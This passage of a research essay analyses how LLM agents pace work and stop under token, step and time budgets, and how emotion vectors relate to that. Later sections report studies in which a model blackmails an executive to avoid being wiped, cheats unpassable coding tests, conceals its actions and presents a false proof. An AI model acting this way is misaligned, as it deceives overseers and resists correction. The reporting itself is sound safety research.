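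Compaction removes much of the reason to hurry, provided the agent knows about it. An agent that stops only because it predicts a cut-off would have kept working if it expected compaction. Compaction didn't keep agents working, which might mean they stop out of habit, but agents that didn't know about it could still have expected a cut-off.

The same account reports that the next model the engineers used, Claude Opus 4.5, had largely lost the behaviour. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the behaviour was gone when they ran Opus 4.5 in the same harness. Neither source gives a rate for either model.

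Better training may have fixed the problem, but the display may also have changed. Opus 4.5 probably did not receive the automatic token counts that may have triggered the behaviour in Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's current documentation lists only Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 as receiving these counts, as does an earlier version from the time of Opus 4.6. A developer could test whether the counts matter by adding similar ones to Opus 4.5's prompts.

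With Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic introduced task budgets, which let developers show the model a countdown again. Anthropic says the model uses the countdown to pace itself and finish gracefully, and that it thinks less as the budget runs down. The model may exceed the budget if stopping in the middle of an action would be more disruptive than completing it.

If the model has information that nothing enforces the budget, finishing on time could reflect a stopping preference. An occasional overrun when stopping has serious drawbacks would also fit a preference better than a simple habit, because the model would be balancing the limit against something else. However, the evidence here is only a product description, and a model that predicted a cut-off could behave in much the same way.

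Task budgets allow a cleaner version of Cognition's trick, because a developer can set the remaining amount after summarising the history. In Anthropic's example, the total is 128,000 tokens and the removed messages used 45,000, so the developer enters 83,000. A researcher could send the same transcript with the remaining amount set to either 83,000 or 10,000, changing only the displayed budget.

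### Forecasting the cost of finishing

An agent that knows its budget still has to judge whether the remaining work will fit within it. *BAGEN*, by Lin and colleagues, tested this judgement against how much more the agent would spend before the run ended. This quantity is similar to the remaining output length, but it covers a whole task.

They used four environments. In Sokoban, the agent solves puzzles by pushing boxes onto targets. Search-R1 contains questions that require several searches, and SWE-bench contains real software problems. In the fourth, the agent manages a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and storage. Each agent first worked without a budget constraint. The researchers then replayed its history up to each turn, added a summary of what it had used so far, and asked the agent for a lower and an upper bound on how much more it would need to finish. The agent could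 also declare the task impossible.

For example, suppose a run uses 2,000 tokens in total and has used 1,200 by the third turn, so it will use 800 more. If the agent predicts that it will use between 500 and 700 more, its interval is too low, which makes it an optimistic miss.

When the models' estimates missed, they were more often too optimistic than too pessimistic in all 20 combinations of model and environment. On SWE-bench, Claude Opus 4.7 solved the most problems, 71.9 percent, but only 30.3 percent of its intervals contained the true cost. GPT-5.2 Instant solved 57.8 percent, and its intervals contained the true cost most often, 44.3 percent of the time. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between task success and budget awareness, but they describe budget awareness as interval accuracy in one place and as predicting feasibility in another.

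Cognition saw a different error, in which Sonnet 4.5 underestimated its allowance. That would make an agent stop too soon. The agents in *BAGEN* underestimated how much they would need to finish, which would make an agent start or continue work that it can't complete within its allowance. An agent could make both errors at once, and their effects on stopping would partly cancel out.

The agents were also slow to recognise failure. On runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget. Their predictions of success dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. A forecast this poor would often come too late to change how an agent paces its work.

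Lin and colleagues then simulated a rule that ends a run as soon as the agent calls the task impossible:

| Model | Failed runs the rule would have stopped | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms at points in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 124 of 215 | 64.1% | 6.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62 of 169 | 28.2% | 2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 101 of 183 | 49.6% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 123 of 221 | 55.7% | 2.8% |
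| Qwen3 235B | 140 of 306 | 38.8% | 4.9% |

In the original runs, the agents had kept going past these points. So an agent can give a correct forecast when asked without having acted on that forecast during the task. It may not have formed the forecast until it was asked, or it may have had no reason to save tokens, since the original runs had no budget.

The result is compatible with a weak halting forecast, but "impossible" can also mean that the agent is stuck. A Sokoban player that has pushed a box into a corner cannot solve the puzzle, however many tokens it has left. *BAGEN* doesn't test for pacing, a stopping preference or a stopping habit, because the agents made their forecasts separately from their decisions.

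Some forecasts may need little more than arithmetic on the displayed usage. If a warehouse run has cost $1,000 after four of twelve turns, the simplest estimate is that the remaining eight turns will also cost $250 each, or $2,000 in total. Lin and colleagues found that agents usually predicted storage use better than this method did, but the method was often just as good for predicting spending.

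Trained models also showed little sign of a general ability to estimate cost. With training, a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy at predicting whether Sokoban runs would succeed rose from 25.5 to about 90 percent. After further training, the intervals it predicted for cost still contained the true cost only 47 percent of the time. Models trained on either Sokoban or Search-R1 and then moved to the other kept only 17 to 36 percent of the reward they had earned on the original task.

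### Adding a visible balance

If agents forecast their costs poorly, a display of the remaining allowance might still help them plan. Liu and colleagues compared search agents with and without their Budget Tracker. Each agent could make up to 100 calls with each of two tools, one for searching and one for opening web pages. The software ended the run when either allowance ran out. Accuracy rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark:

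| Model | BrowseComp, without → with | BrowseComp-ZH, without → with | HLE-Search, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.6% → 14.6% | 31.5% → 32.9% | 20.5% → 21.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.7% → 10.7% | 26.5% → 28.7% | 14.7% → 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2% → 14.0% | 29.1% → 31.1% | 20.5% → 23.0% |

These are averages over three runs, and several of the gains are no larger than the variation between runs. The result is still fairly convincing because the differences are consistently in the same direction.

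Some of the benefit may come from the advice that accompanies the counts. The tracker starts with guidance on how to use tools at different budget levels, and every later update includes an instruction to make the best use of the available resources. A fairer control would give the agent the same advice without the counts. Without that control, the experiment doesn't show how much the counts contribute.

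Without the tracker, larger budgets had a limited effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.77 searches with a budget of 30 and 14.24 with a budget of 100. At 100, the largest budget, it stopped with about 86 searches left on average, so it can't have stopped because its budget was low.

In another experiment, each time the agent proposed an answer, the software told it that budget remained and asked it to keep exploring. The run ended only when the agent had declined to use a tool five times in a row. This improved accuracy up to a point, even without the tracker, so some of the early stops had left useful work undone. Beyond that point, agents kept declining to search even though the software had told them that budget remained, probably because they judged, rightly or wrongly, that more searching wouldn't help with the task.

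The tracker results fit pacing best, because a visible balance helped agents use a larger share of a large budget. A halting forecast could also contribute, since an agent that sees 86 calls left has no reason to expect a cut-off soon. The experiment provides little evidence about a stopping preference or a stopping habit, because most runs ended far from the limit and the software prevented the others from going past it.

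### One budget for six problems

Deciding how to divide a budget is harder when several tasks share it. In *R³-Bench*, a model receives six problems at once and can spend its budget on them in any order. The benchmark has 50 of these six-problem sets in each of three domains: mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning. To put every model under similar pressure, *R³-Bench* measured how much each model used without a limit, then gave it either 20 or 80 percent of that amount.

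They also ran every problem separately at different budget levels, five times per level. From these runs, they worked out how an "oracle" with full knowledge of the results would have divided the shared budget. The following figures are for programming in the agentic version, where the model uses tools and sees how many actions remain. Each is the average number of problems solved out of six:

| Model | 20% budget: model | 20% budget: oracle | 80% budget: model | 80% budget: oracle |
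|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.60 | 4.90 | 4.10 | 5.53 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2.78 | 2.96 | 4.72 | 5.46 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.02 | 3.90 | 4.06 | 5.06 |
| Hy-3 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.38 | 3.56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.92 | 2.00 | 4.80 | 5.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.24 | 3.56 | 4.52 | 5.08 |

Across both versions of the test and all domains, the oracle did better than the model in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. Some gap is inevitable because the oracle is given information that no agent could have at the start of a contest, namely which problems the model can solve and how much of the budget each one takes.

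The paper also compares the models with an equal split, which gives each problem one sixth of the budget. In the tool-free version with the larger budget, the equal split beat several models' own choices (three of six according to the abstract, four according to the results section). This comparison also favors the equal split, because it counts a problem as solved if any of several separate attempts succeeded within the problem's share, while the model in the contest got only one attempt. With five attempts that each have a 20 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent.

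Other evidence of poor allocation doesn't depend on the oracle or the equal split. Models seem to have used much of their output on whichever problem came first. Although the problems came in random order, every model in the tool-free version was less accurate on the sixth problem than on the first, at both budget levels. Under the tighter budget, models used between 20.5 and 52.9 percent of the output that the researchers could attribute to a problem on the first one, compared with an equal share of 16.7 percent.

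In the agentic version, the reasons models missed problems changed with the budget. Under the tight budget, four of the six models most often missed problems because they had used the budget on other problems. Under the looser one, four models most often missed problems because they had stopped after partial progress. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 67 percent of the misses that the researchers could classify, and GPT-5.5 in 55 percent. These were problems that the same model had solved on its own, using an amount of budget that would have fitted into the oracle's plan.

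A model that stops after partial progress may be pacing itself badly by saving actions for later problems. It may also have a habit of stopping as the counter falls, or have wrongly judged that further work on the problem was pointless. The benchmark can't distinguish a prediction of being halted from a preference for stopping, because the software blocks every counted action beyond the limit.

A simple rule sometimes allocated actions better than the model did. The researchers made three models look at every problem before spending a second counted action on any problem. On programming, under the tight budget, this raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score from 2.60 to 4.10 and also helped the other two models. On abstract reasoning, it reduced Hy-3's score from 1.22 to 0.48. The models could see their remaining balance throughout, but they lacked a good way to decide where the next action would help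 most.

### Limits in minutes

Time limits differ from these budgets because elapsed time may leave no trace in the text. Suppose two runs contain the same tokens, but a search took one second in the first and six minutes in the second. If no timestamp or other clue records the delay, the model performs the same computation in both runs, so no probe could detect the delay and it could not affect when the model stops.

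A model can estimate elapsed time from the length of its text if it knows how fast it writes. At 50 tokens per second, 3,000 tokens take a minute. But the speed depends on the server, and tool calls take varying amounts of time. Time is much easier to track in the warehouse environment used by Lin and colleagues, because 24 simulated weeks pass in 12 turns. An agent there can count four turns and know that eight weeks have passed, without a sense of clock time.

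*AgentTime* found that agents failed even with timestamps. They could read the time but did not fit their work to the period the user had asked for, which suggests weak pacing. To test for an internal clock, researchers would have to remove the timestamps and vary either the delays or the amount of text. An agent whose estimates change with the amount of text but not with the delays is estimating time from the number of tokens.

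### Training agents to keep to a budget

Most of the agents described so far had either an enforced limit or no limit. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, measured what agents do when they are told their budget but can exceed it. They trained models with four and nine billion parameters, mainly on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to carry out requests in simulated apps. At every turn, the agent sees its total and remaining budget, measured in steps, tokens or calls to the apps.

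Before this training, the display had little effect. With a budget of 36 steps, the larger model completed 37 percent of tasks within budget and the smaller one 19 percent. When the budget was in tokens, the larger model finished within it in fewer than half of its runs. Agents trained with a reward for task success alone still complied poorly with the budget, although they saw the same counts.

Lamb and colleagues compared this with a range of rewards that depend on the budget. Three of them differ in a way that matters here:

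| Outcome | Success only | Cut-off at the limit | Zero for overspending | Penalty for overspending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success within budget | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Failure within budget | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Success over budget | 1 | cannot occur | 0 | −1 |
| Failure over budget | 0 | cannot occur | 0 | −1 |

An agent with one step left and an unfinished task can use that step to end the run, or it can overspend to complete the task. If only success is rewarded, completing the task earns 1 and stopping earns 0. If overspending cancels the reward, both choices earn 0. With the penalty, completing the task earns −1, so stopping earns more. The penalty therefore rewards the choices of an agent that values keeping to the limit above any benefit of further work.

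When the software did not cut the agents off, those trained with the penalty generally stayed within budget most often. But their success rate within budget was on average 6.00 percentage points below that of the best method at each budget, compared with 3.33 points for agents that simply received zero for overspending. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the penalty may make agents hesitant near the limit, so they give up some successes to avoid an overrun.

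Much of the improvement from budget-based rewards seems to come from pacing. Three of the agents trained with these rewards made about 1.9 app calls per step when they had ten steps, and 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32. Agents trained only on success made about one call per step with either budget. The prompt advised all the agents to combine calls, but only those trained with budget-based rewards learned to do it more when steps were scarce.

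Better pacing makes the compliance figures hard to interpret, because an efficient agent may finish before the limit matters. To test for a stopping preference, researchers would need to count separately the runs in which the agent left the task unfinished although it could have continued.

The penalty result is still the best behavioural evidence so far that a model can learn to respect a limit without a cut-off. The penalised agents could run past the budget during this training, so they did not learn to stop by having their runs cut short there. But the prompt or their earlier training might have led them to expect a cut-off. Their behaviour could therefore reflect either a preference for stopping or a prediction that the run would be ended.

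The agents would behave the same way if the penalty had trained them into a habit of ending a run whenever the displayed balance was low. They also complied at budget sizes they had not trained on, and on a different set of personal-assistant tasks. This makes a habit tied to particular numbers unlikely, but a habit triggered by any low balance would carry over just as well. To distinguish that habit from a preference, researchers could keep displaying the low balance but tell the agents that extra steps are welcome.

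These agents would also be useful for testing interpretability methods, because their training histories are known. Some were trained with a cut-off at the limit, and others with a penalty for exceeding it. A method meant to distinguish an agent's expectation of being halted from a learned aversion to exceeding the limit should be able to find some difference between the two groups.

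## Whether a shrinking budget reaches signals of value

If training with a penalty for overspending gave some agents a preference for stopping, those agents should both represent a low remaining budget internally and rank another search lower because of it. To test this, researchers need an internal signal of how good or bad an outcome is for the model, and evidence that the remaining budget changes that signal.

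In reinforcement learning, the standard signal of value is the value estimate, a prediction of how much reward an agent will still collect from its current state. The nearest evidence for a language model under a token budget concerns emotion concepts, a looser kind of signal. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations for 171 such concepts, and one of their examples is a coding session using up its token budget. They take no position on whether the model feels anything, so "desperate" and "happy" are names for these directions.

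### Making the emotion vectors

Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion word, which comes to 1,200 stories per emotion and about 205,000 in total. The instructions ruled out the word itself and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through actions, dialogue and circumstances. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged the residual stream from the 50th token of each story onwards. The vector for an emotion e is

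v_e = mean(h | stories about e) − mean(h | stories about all the emotions).

They then found the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral dialogues and removed those directions from every vector. They took most of their measurements at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.

The vectors respond to a text's meaning as well as its wording. When a user reports taking a painkiller, the "afraid" vector becomes more active as the dose rises to a dangerous level, even though the rest of the prompt stays the same. The vectors track the emotion that matters for the next stretch of text, whichever character it belongs to, rather than a lasting mood of the assistant.

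Sofroniew and colleagues trained a separate classifier to look for a lasting emotional state. The classifier did well on dialogues like those in its training data, but the passages in ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content. So even if a low budget activates the "desperate" direction at one point in a session, that activation may be gone by the time the agent decides to stop. Later tokens could still retrieve the earlier information through attention.

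### Steering choices between activities

To test whether the vectors affect preferences, the researchers listed 64 activities, from explaining science in simple terms to helping with fraud. The model chose between the activities in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs, and the researchers used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. In a separate prompt, they asked how the model would feel about each activity and measured how active the vectors were on the words that named it. The correlation with the ratings was 0.71 for "blissful" and −0.74 for "hostile", so each vector alone accounts for about half of the variation in the ratings.

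They then split the activities into two groups of 32 and added a vector to the activations on the words for one of the groups. The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of the steered activities by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a steered activity that had been evenly matched with another would win about 77 percent of the time with "blissful" and 15 percent with "hostile".

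Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering closely followed the original correlation with preference (r = 0.85). This is good evidence that the model's stated choices depend on something along these directions, because if any disturbance of that size shifted the ratings, vectors unrelated to preference would have shifted them too.

It is less clear whether the steered model still understood its options. The steering strength was 0.5, meaning the added vector was half as long as a typical activation. In a separate test with "blissful" at a strength of 0.3, the model called defrauding elderly people delightful. At 0.5, it wrote about brightening someone's day and no longer mentioned fraud. The ratings may therefore have changed partly because the model's understanding of the activity changed. Similarly, if steering made "submit now" more attractive to a search agent, the agent might no longer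 recognize that its answer was incomplete.

Several of the activities involve limits, haste or interruption:

| Activity | Elo rating | Activation of "blissful" |
|---|---|---|
| Taking care of something important to someone | 2,465 | 0.009 |
| Having a much longer context window | 2,034 | 0.019 |
| Formatting data into tables | 1,374 | 0.008 |
| Facing an interruption in the middle of an explanation | 1,215 | 0.007 |
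| Having to respond in a rush | 1,139 | 0.001 |
| Working under arbitrary constraints that make a task harder | 1,104 | 0.007 |
| Resisting shutdown or modification | 1,008 | −0.009 |

The model ranks a longer context window far above a rushed answer or an arbitrary constraint, so it prefers more room to less. But this preference is about where the limit is set. An agent could prefer a budget of twenty searches to one of ten and still refuse to make an eleventh search when it has only ten. None of the 64 activities offers a choice between stopping at a budget and exceeding it, the choice that would reveal L, the dislike of an overrun.

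The "blissful" vector also fails to reflect part of the ranking. It is almost as active for arbitrary constraints as for taking care of something important, even though their ratings differ by more than 1,300 points. If a budget lowered an option's rank the way arbitrary constraints do, this vector's activity might barely change.

The ratings also suggest that training can change how a model ranks resisting shutdown. Before assistant training, the model ranked it above seven of the eight neutral activities, such as translation and formatting, but afterwards it ranked it below all eight. These rankings come from answers to a question about preferences, so they may not predict what the model does when it faces a shutdown.

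### The session at 501,000 tokens

The token-budget case comes from a session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. "Happy" is active when the model writes in its reasoning that the user wants to continue with the implementation. The model then writes, "We're at 501k tokens, so I need to be efficient", and moves on to the remaining tasks. At this point "desperate" becomes active and "happy" falls. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the model associates token limits with negative reactions by the assistant.

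The researchers ranked more than 6,000 evaluation transcripts by the average activation of each vector and took their examples, including this passage, from the top fifty for each. A single passage chosen this way shows that the "desperate" vector can become active when an agent mentions its budget, but not how often this happens. The researchers also scaled the activations separately for each transcript, so the plotted values don't show whether the response was stronger here than in another session.

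Nobody changed the budget while keeping the rest of the session the same. Repeating the session with 101,000 tokens used instead of 501,000, and the same work left to do, would show whether the number mattered. Varying the total budget would also help, because the 501,000 figure counts only tokens used, and the agent may have read it from a printed counter.

Cognition found that Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up too early near its context limit, but this session doesn't show that "desperate" was the cause. The agent decided to work more efficiently and carried on, which looks more like pacing than stopping. The researchers did not steer the session or measure when the agent stopped, so there is no evidence here connecting the signal to a decision to stop.

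### Desperation under steering

The evidence that "desperate" affects behaviour comes from two other settings. In the first, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. At 4:53 pm, it reads that the company will wipe it at 5 pm and that the executive in charge is having an affair. "Desperate" is highly active while the model weighs its options and decides on blackmail. Sofroniew and colleagues used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognises the scenario as a test.

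In the second setting, the model has to write code that passes a set of tests, but no honest solution can pass them all. It can report this, or cheat with code that satisfies the tests without doing the job. One task asks for a function that adds up a list of 100,000 numbers in a ten-thousandth of a second. (This limit applies to the program, not to the agent that writes it.) The rates at a steering strength of 0.05 were:

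| Steering | Blackmail in one scenario | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Against "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Against "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven such coding tasks, cheating rose from about 5 percent with strong steering against "desperate" to about 70 percent with strong steering towards it. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports the 22 percent as a rate across a suite of blackmail scenarios, while the paper reports it for a single scenario. This discrepancy doesn't change the direction of the effect.

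These results are much stronger evidence than the coding session, because the researchers changed the signal and the behaviour changed as a result. They also suggest what "desperate" might do in an agent that is short of tokens. In the email scenario, it made the model more likely to resist the coming halt. On the coding tasks, it made the model less likely to take the honest course of stopping with a test still failing. In both cases, the vector made the model less likely to accept an unfinished or unwelcome end. If it worked the same way at 501,000 tokens, we would expect the model to take shortcuts to finish the remaining tasks rather than prefer to stop at the limit.

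However, steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so "desperate" doesn't simply measure how bad things are, and pleasantness alone doesn't explain the effect. The email scenario also combines a deadline with a threat, leverage over the person responsible and a lack of alternatives. To learn what the deadline contributes, researchers would have to give Alex seven hours instead of seven minutes and leave everything else unchanged.

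### Three readings of the session

The rise in "desperate" at 501,000 tokens has at least three possible explanations. The model may represent the limit itself as bad, it may represent the unfinished work as bad, or it may simply recognise a situation that people would find stressful.

"Happy" fell as the model stated its token count, which is weak evidence that the model disliked the limit itself. But the user had already told the model that work remained, so the count may have mattered only because it meant the work might not get finished.

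Worry about unfinished work fits better with the other transcripts. During the list task, the "desperate" vector rose as the agent's attempts failed and fell once its shortcut passed the tests. The agent was not short of tokens, so the vector responds to trouble with a task even without budget pressure. In the coding session, too, the model's next thought was about the remaining tasks.

The third explanation, which assumes the least, is that the "desperate" vector responds to descriptions of scarcity, whether or not the shortage affects how the model ranks its options. One of the stories used to derive the vector is about a man whose rent check has bounced and who has three projects due by Monday that he can't finish. The vector also raises the scores of words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt". An agent with few tokens and a lot of work left resembles the people in these stories, so a description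 of its situation might activate the vector.

Researchers could distinguish the first two explanations by letting the agent finish all its tasks just before the budget runs out. "Desperate" should stay high if the limit is causing it and fall if the unfinished work is. The third explanation is harder to exclude, because the vectors respond to any character. "Desperate" would probably also rise if the model read about a human programmer running out of time. That wouldn't show that the assistant has nothing at stake, since the model could use the same direction in both cases. To find out, researchers would have to change the signal during the coding session and see whether the agent's choices changed.

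### Distress about the limit and distress about the task

In the decision model of the search agent, suppose one more search would be worth G = 4. If the harness will almost certainly enforce the limit, a pure forecaster and an agent with a stopping preference both lose the same 4 points when the budget runs out. If "desperate" tracks the loss of useful work, it should rise in both agents, so a rise would be weak evidence about which one we have.

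Now suppose the agent has finished its work, so G = 0. An agent with a stopping preference then loses nothing by ending at the limit. If a signal of bad outcomes still rises as the agent uses its last search, the agent represents reaching the limit as bad in itself. That would count against a stopping preference, because the agent would be averse to the outcome it supposedly prefers.

An agent that wants to keep to its limit might be distressed because it expects to exceed it, as a careful person might worry about overspending. That distress would also be about the limit, but it would support a preference for stopping. Using tasks that are already finished avoids this problem, because the agent then has no reason to overrun.

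Testing a limit that nobody enforces could be informative even when useful work remains. A pure forecaster loses nothing by reaching such a limit, while an agent with L = 6 still gives up the 4 points. If a signal of lost value persisted without enforcement, it would therefore favour a stopping preference over pure forecasting, in line with the earlier table of predictions. But this inference holds only if the signal tracks value, and a vector that responds to stressful descriptions might rise when either agent reads "0 left".

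### Emotions or situations

Hiranya Peiris, a cosmologist, doubts that the vectors track emotions. In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026), Peiris proposes that the model represents features of its situation, such as how many options remain, how severe the constraints are and whether anyone is watching. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector made from emotional stories will partly match the model's representation of the situation. On this account, the "desperate" signal at 501,000 tokens would mean something like "an agent whose options are narrowing", and steering with the vector would work because it also shifts that representation.

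Her evidence comes mostly from Anthropic's system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for a later and more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one set of experiments, vectors for positive emotions made destructive actions more likely, and vectors for negative emotions made them less likely. A vector for a "perfectionist" personality, which is not an emotion, also made them less likely, as "paranoid" did. Peiris argues that both may put the model into a cautious context. In another episode, the model tried to prove something unprovable. "Desperate" rose during its honest attempts and fell when it settled on a trivial approach, and "satisfied" rose as it presented an incorrect proof.

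The wrong proof is weaker evidence than she suggests, because people are also satisfied with proofs they wrongly believe are correct. An emotion depends on what someone believes about the situation, so the two accounts predict the same pattern here.

Peiris also points out that steering towards "desperate" made Sonnet 4.5 cheat without sounding desperate. This objection has some merit, because Sofroniew and colleagues define functional emotions as patterns of expression as well as behaviour. But a person can do something desperate while appearing composed. Later in her note, Peiris describes the result as a change in the output's tone and not in the behaviour. This is backwards, because on the list task cheating rose from 30 to 100 percent while the tone stayed calm.

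Her objection to the method is harder to answer. Stories about desperate people are nearly always about people who are short of money, time or options, so averaging them can't separate the emotion from the shortage. Sofroniew and colleagues checked whether the vectors just carry the content of the stories. They asked the model "What just happened?" while steering it, and it did not invent events from the stories. This rules out specific content such as bounced checks and lost jobs, but not a general representation of narrowing options. The difference between desperation and shortage matters for budgets because a representation of shortage could inform any of the four uses of a remaining allowance without marking the limit as good or bad.

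Peiris proposes several tests using the system card's other main tool, a dictionary of sparse features like the one used in the line-breaking study. One would check whether features linked to cheating become active before "desperate" rises. If they do, "desperate" probably didn't set off the cheating, although it could still have contributed later. Another would apply the emotion vectors to episodes in which the model hid what it had done. If the vectors stayed flat while concealment features were strongly active, monitoring emotions would miss some of the most dangerous behaviour.

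Sofroniew and colleagues don't seem to have published a direct reply, but they anticipated part of the criticism in their paper. They accept that the model probably acquired these representations by learning to predict characters in human writing, and argue that the representations still matter because the assistant is a character the model plays. They thereby answer the objection that the vectors are mere role-play, but not the objection that the vectors mix emotions with situations. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, compare the claim with how emotions function in biological systems and ask what it would take for the model's "functional emotions" to serve the same functions as human ones.

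A fall in the "happy" vector can't simply be read as a fall in value, because results differ on how emotion vectors relate to preference. In Sonnet 4.5, the vectors that correlated with preference for an activity were mostly those for pleasant emotions, and intense emotions correlated with lower preference. According to Peiris, the Mythos Preview system card reports that task preference correlated positively with intensity in every model (0.35 to 0.43), while its correlation with pleasantness ranged from −0.14 to 0.22. The system card therefore interprets the vectors as tracking engagement rather than positive feeling. The tasks and models differed, so this doesn't refute the Sonnet 4.5 result.

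Sofroniew and colleagues did not combine their preference test with a time limit or a token budget, and Peiris's account of the later test mentions no such comparison. Their method could be used to offer the model a choice between submitting after ten searches and making an eleventh that the user has said is welcome, while the number of searches left varies separately from the amount of work left. The ratings would show whether the model ranks going over budget below submitting, and steering could test whether that ranking depends on the emotion vectors.
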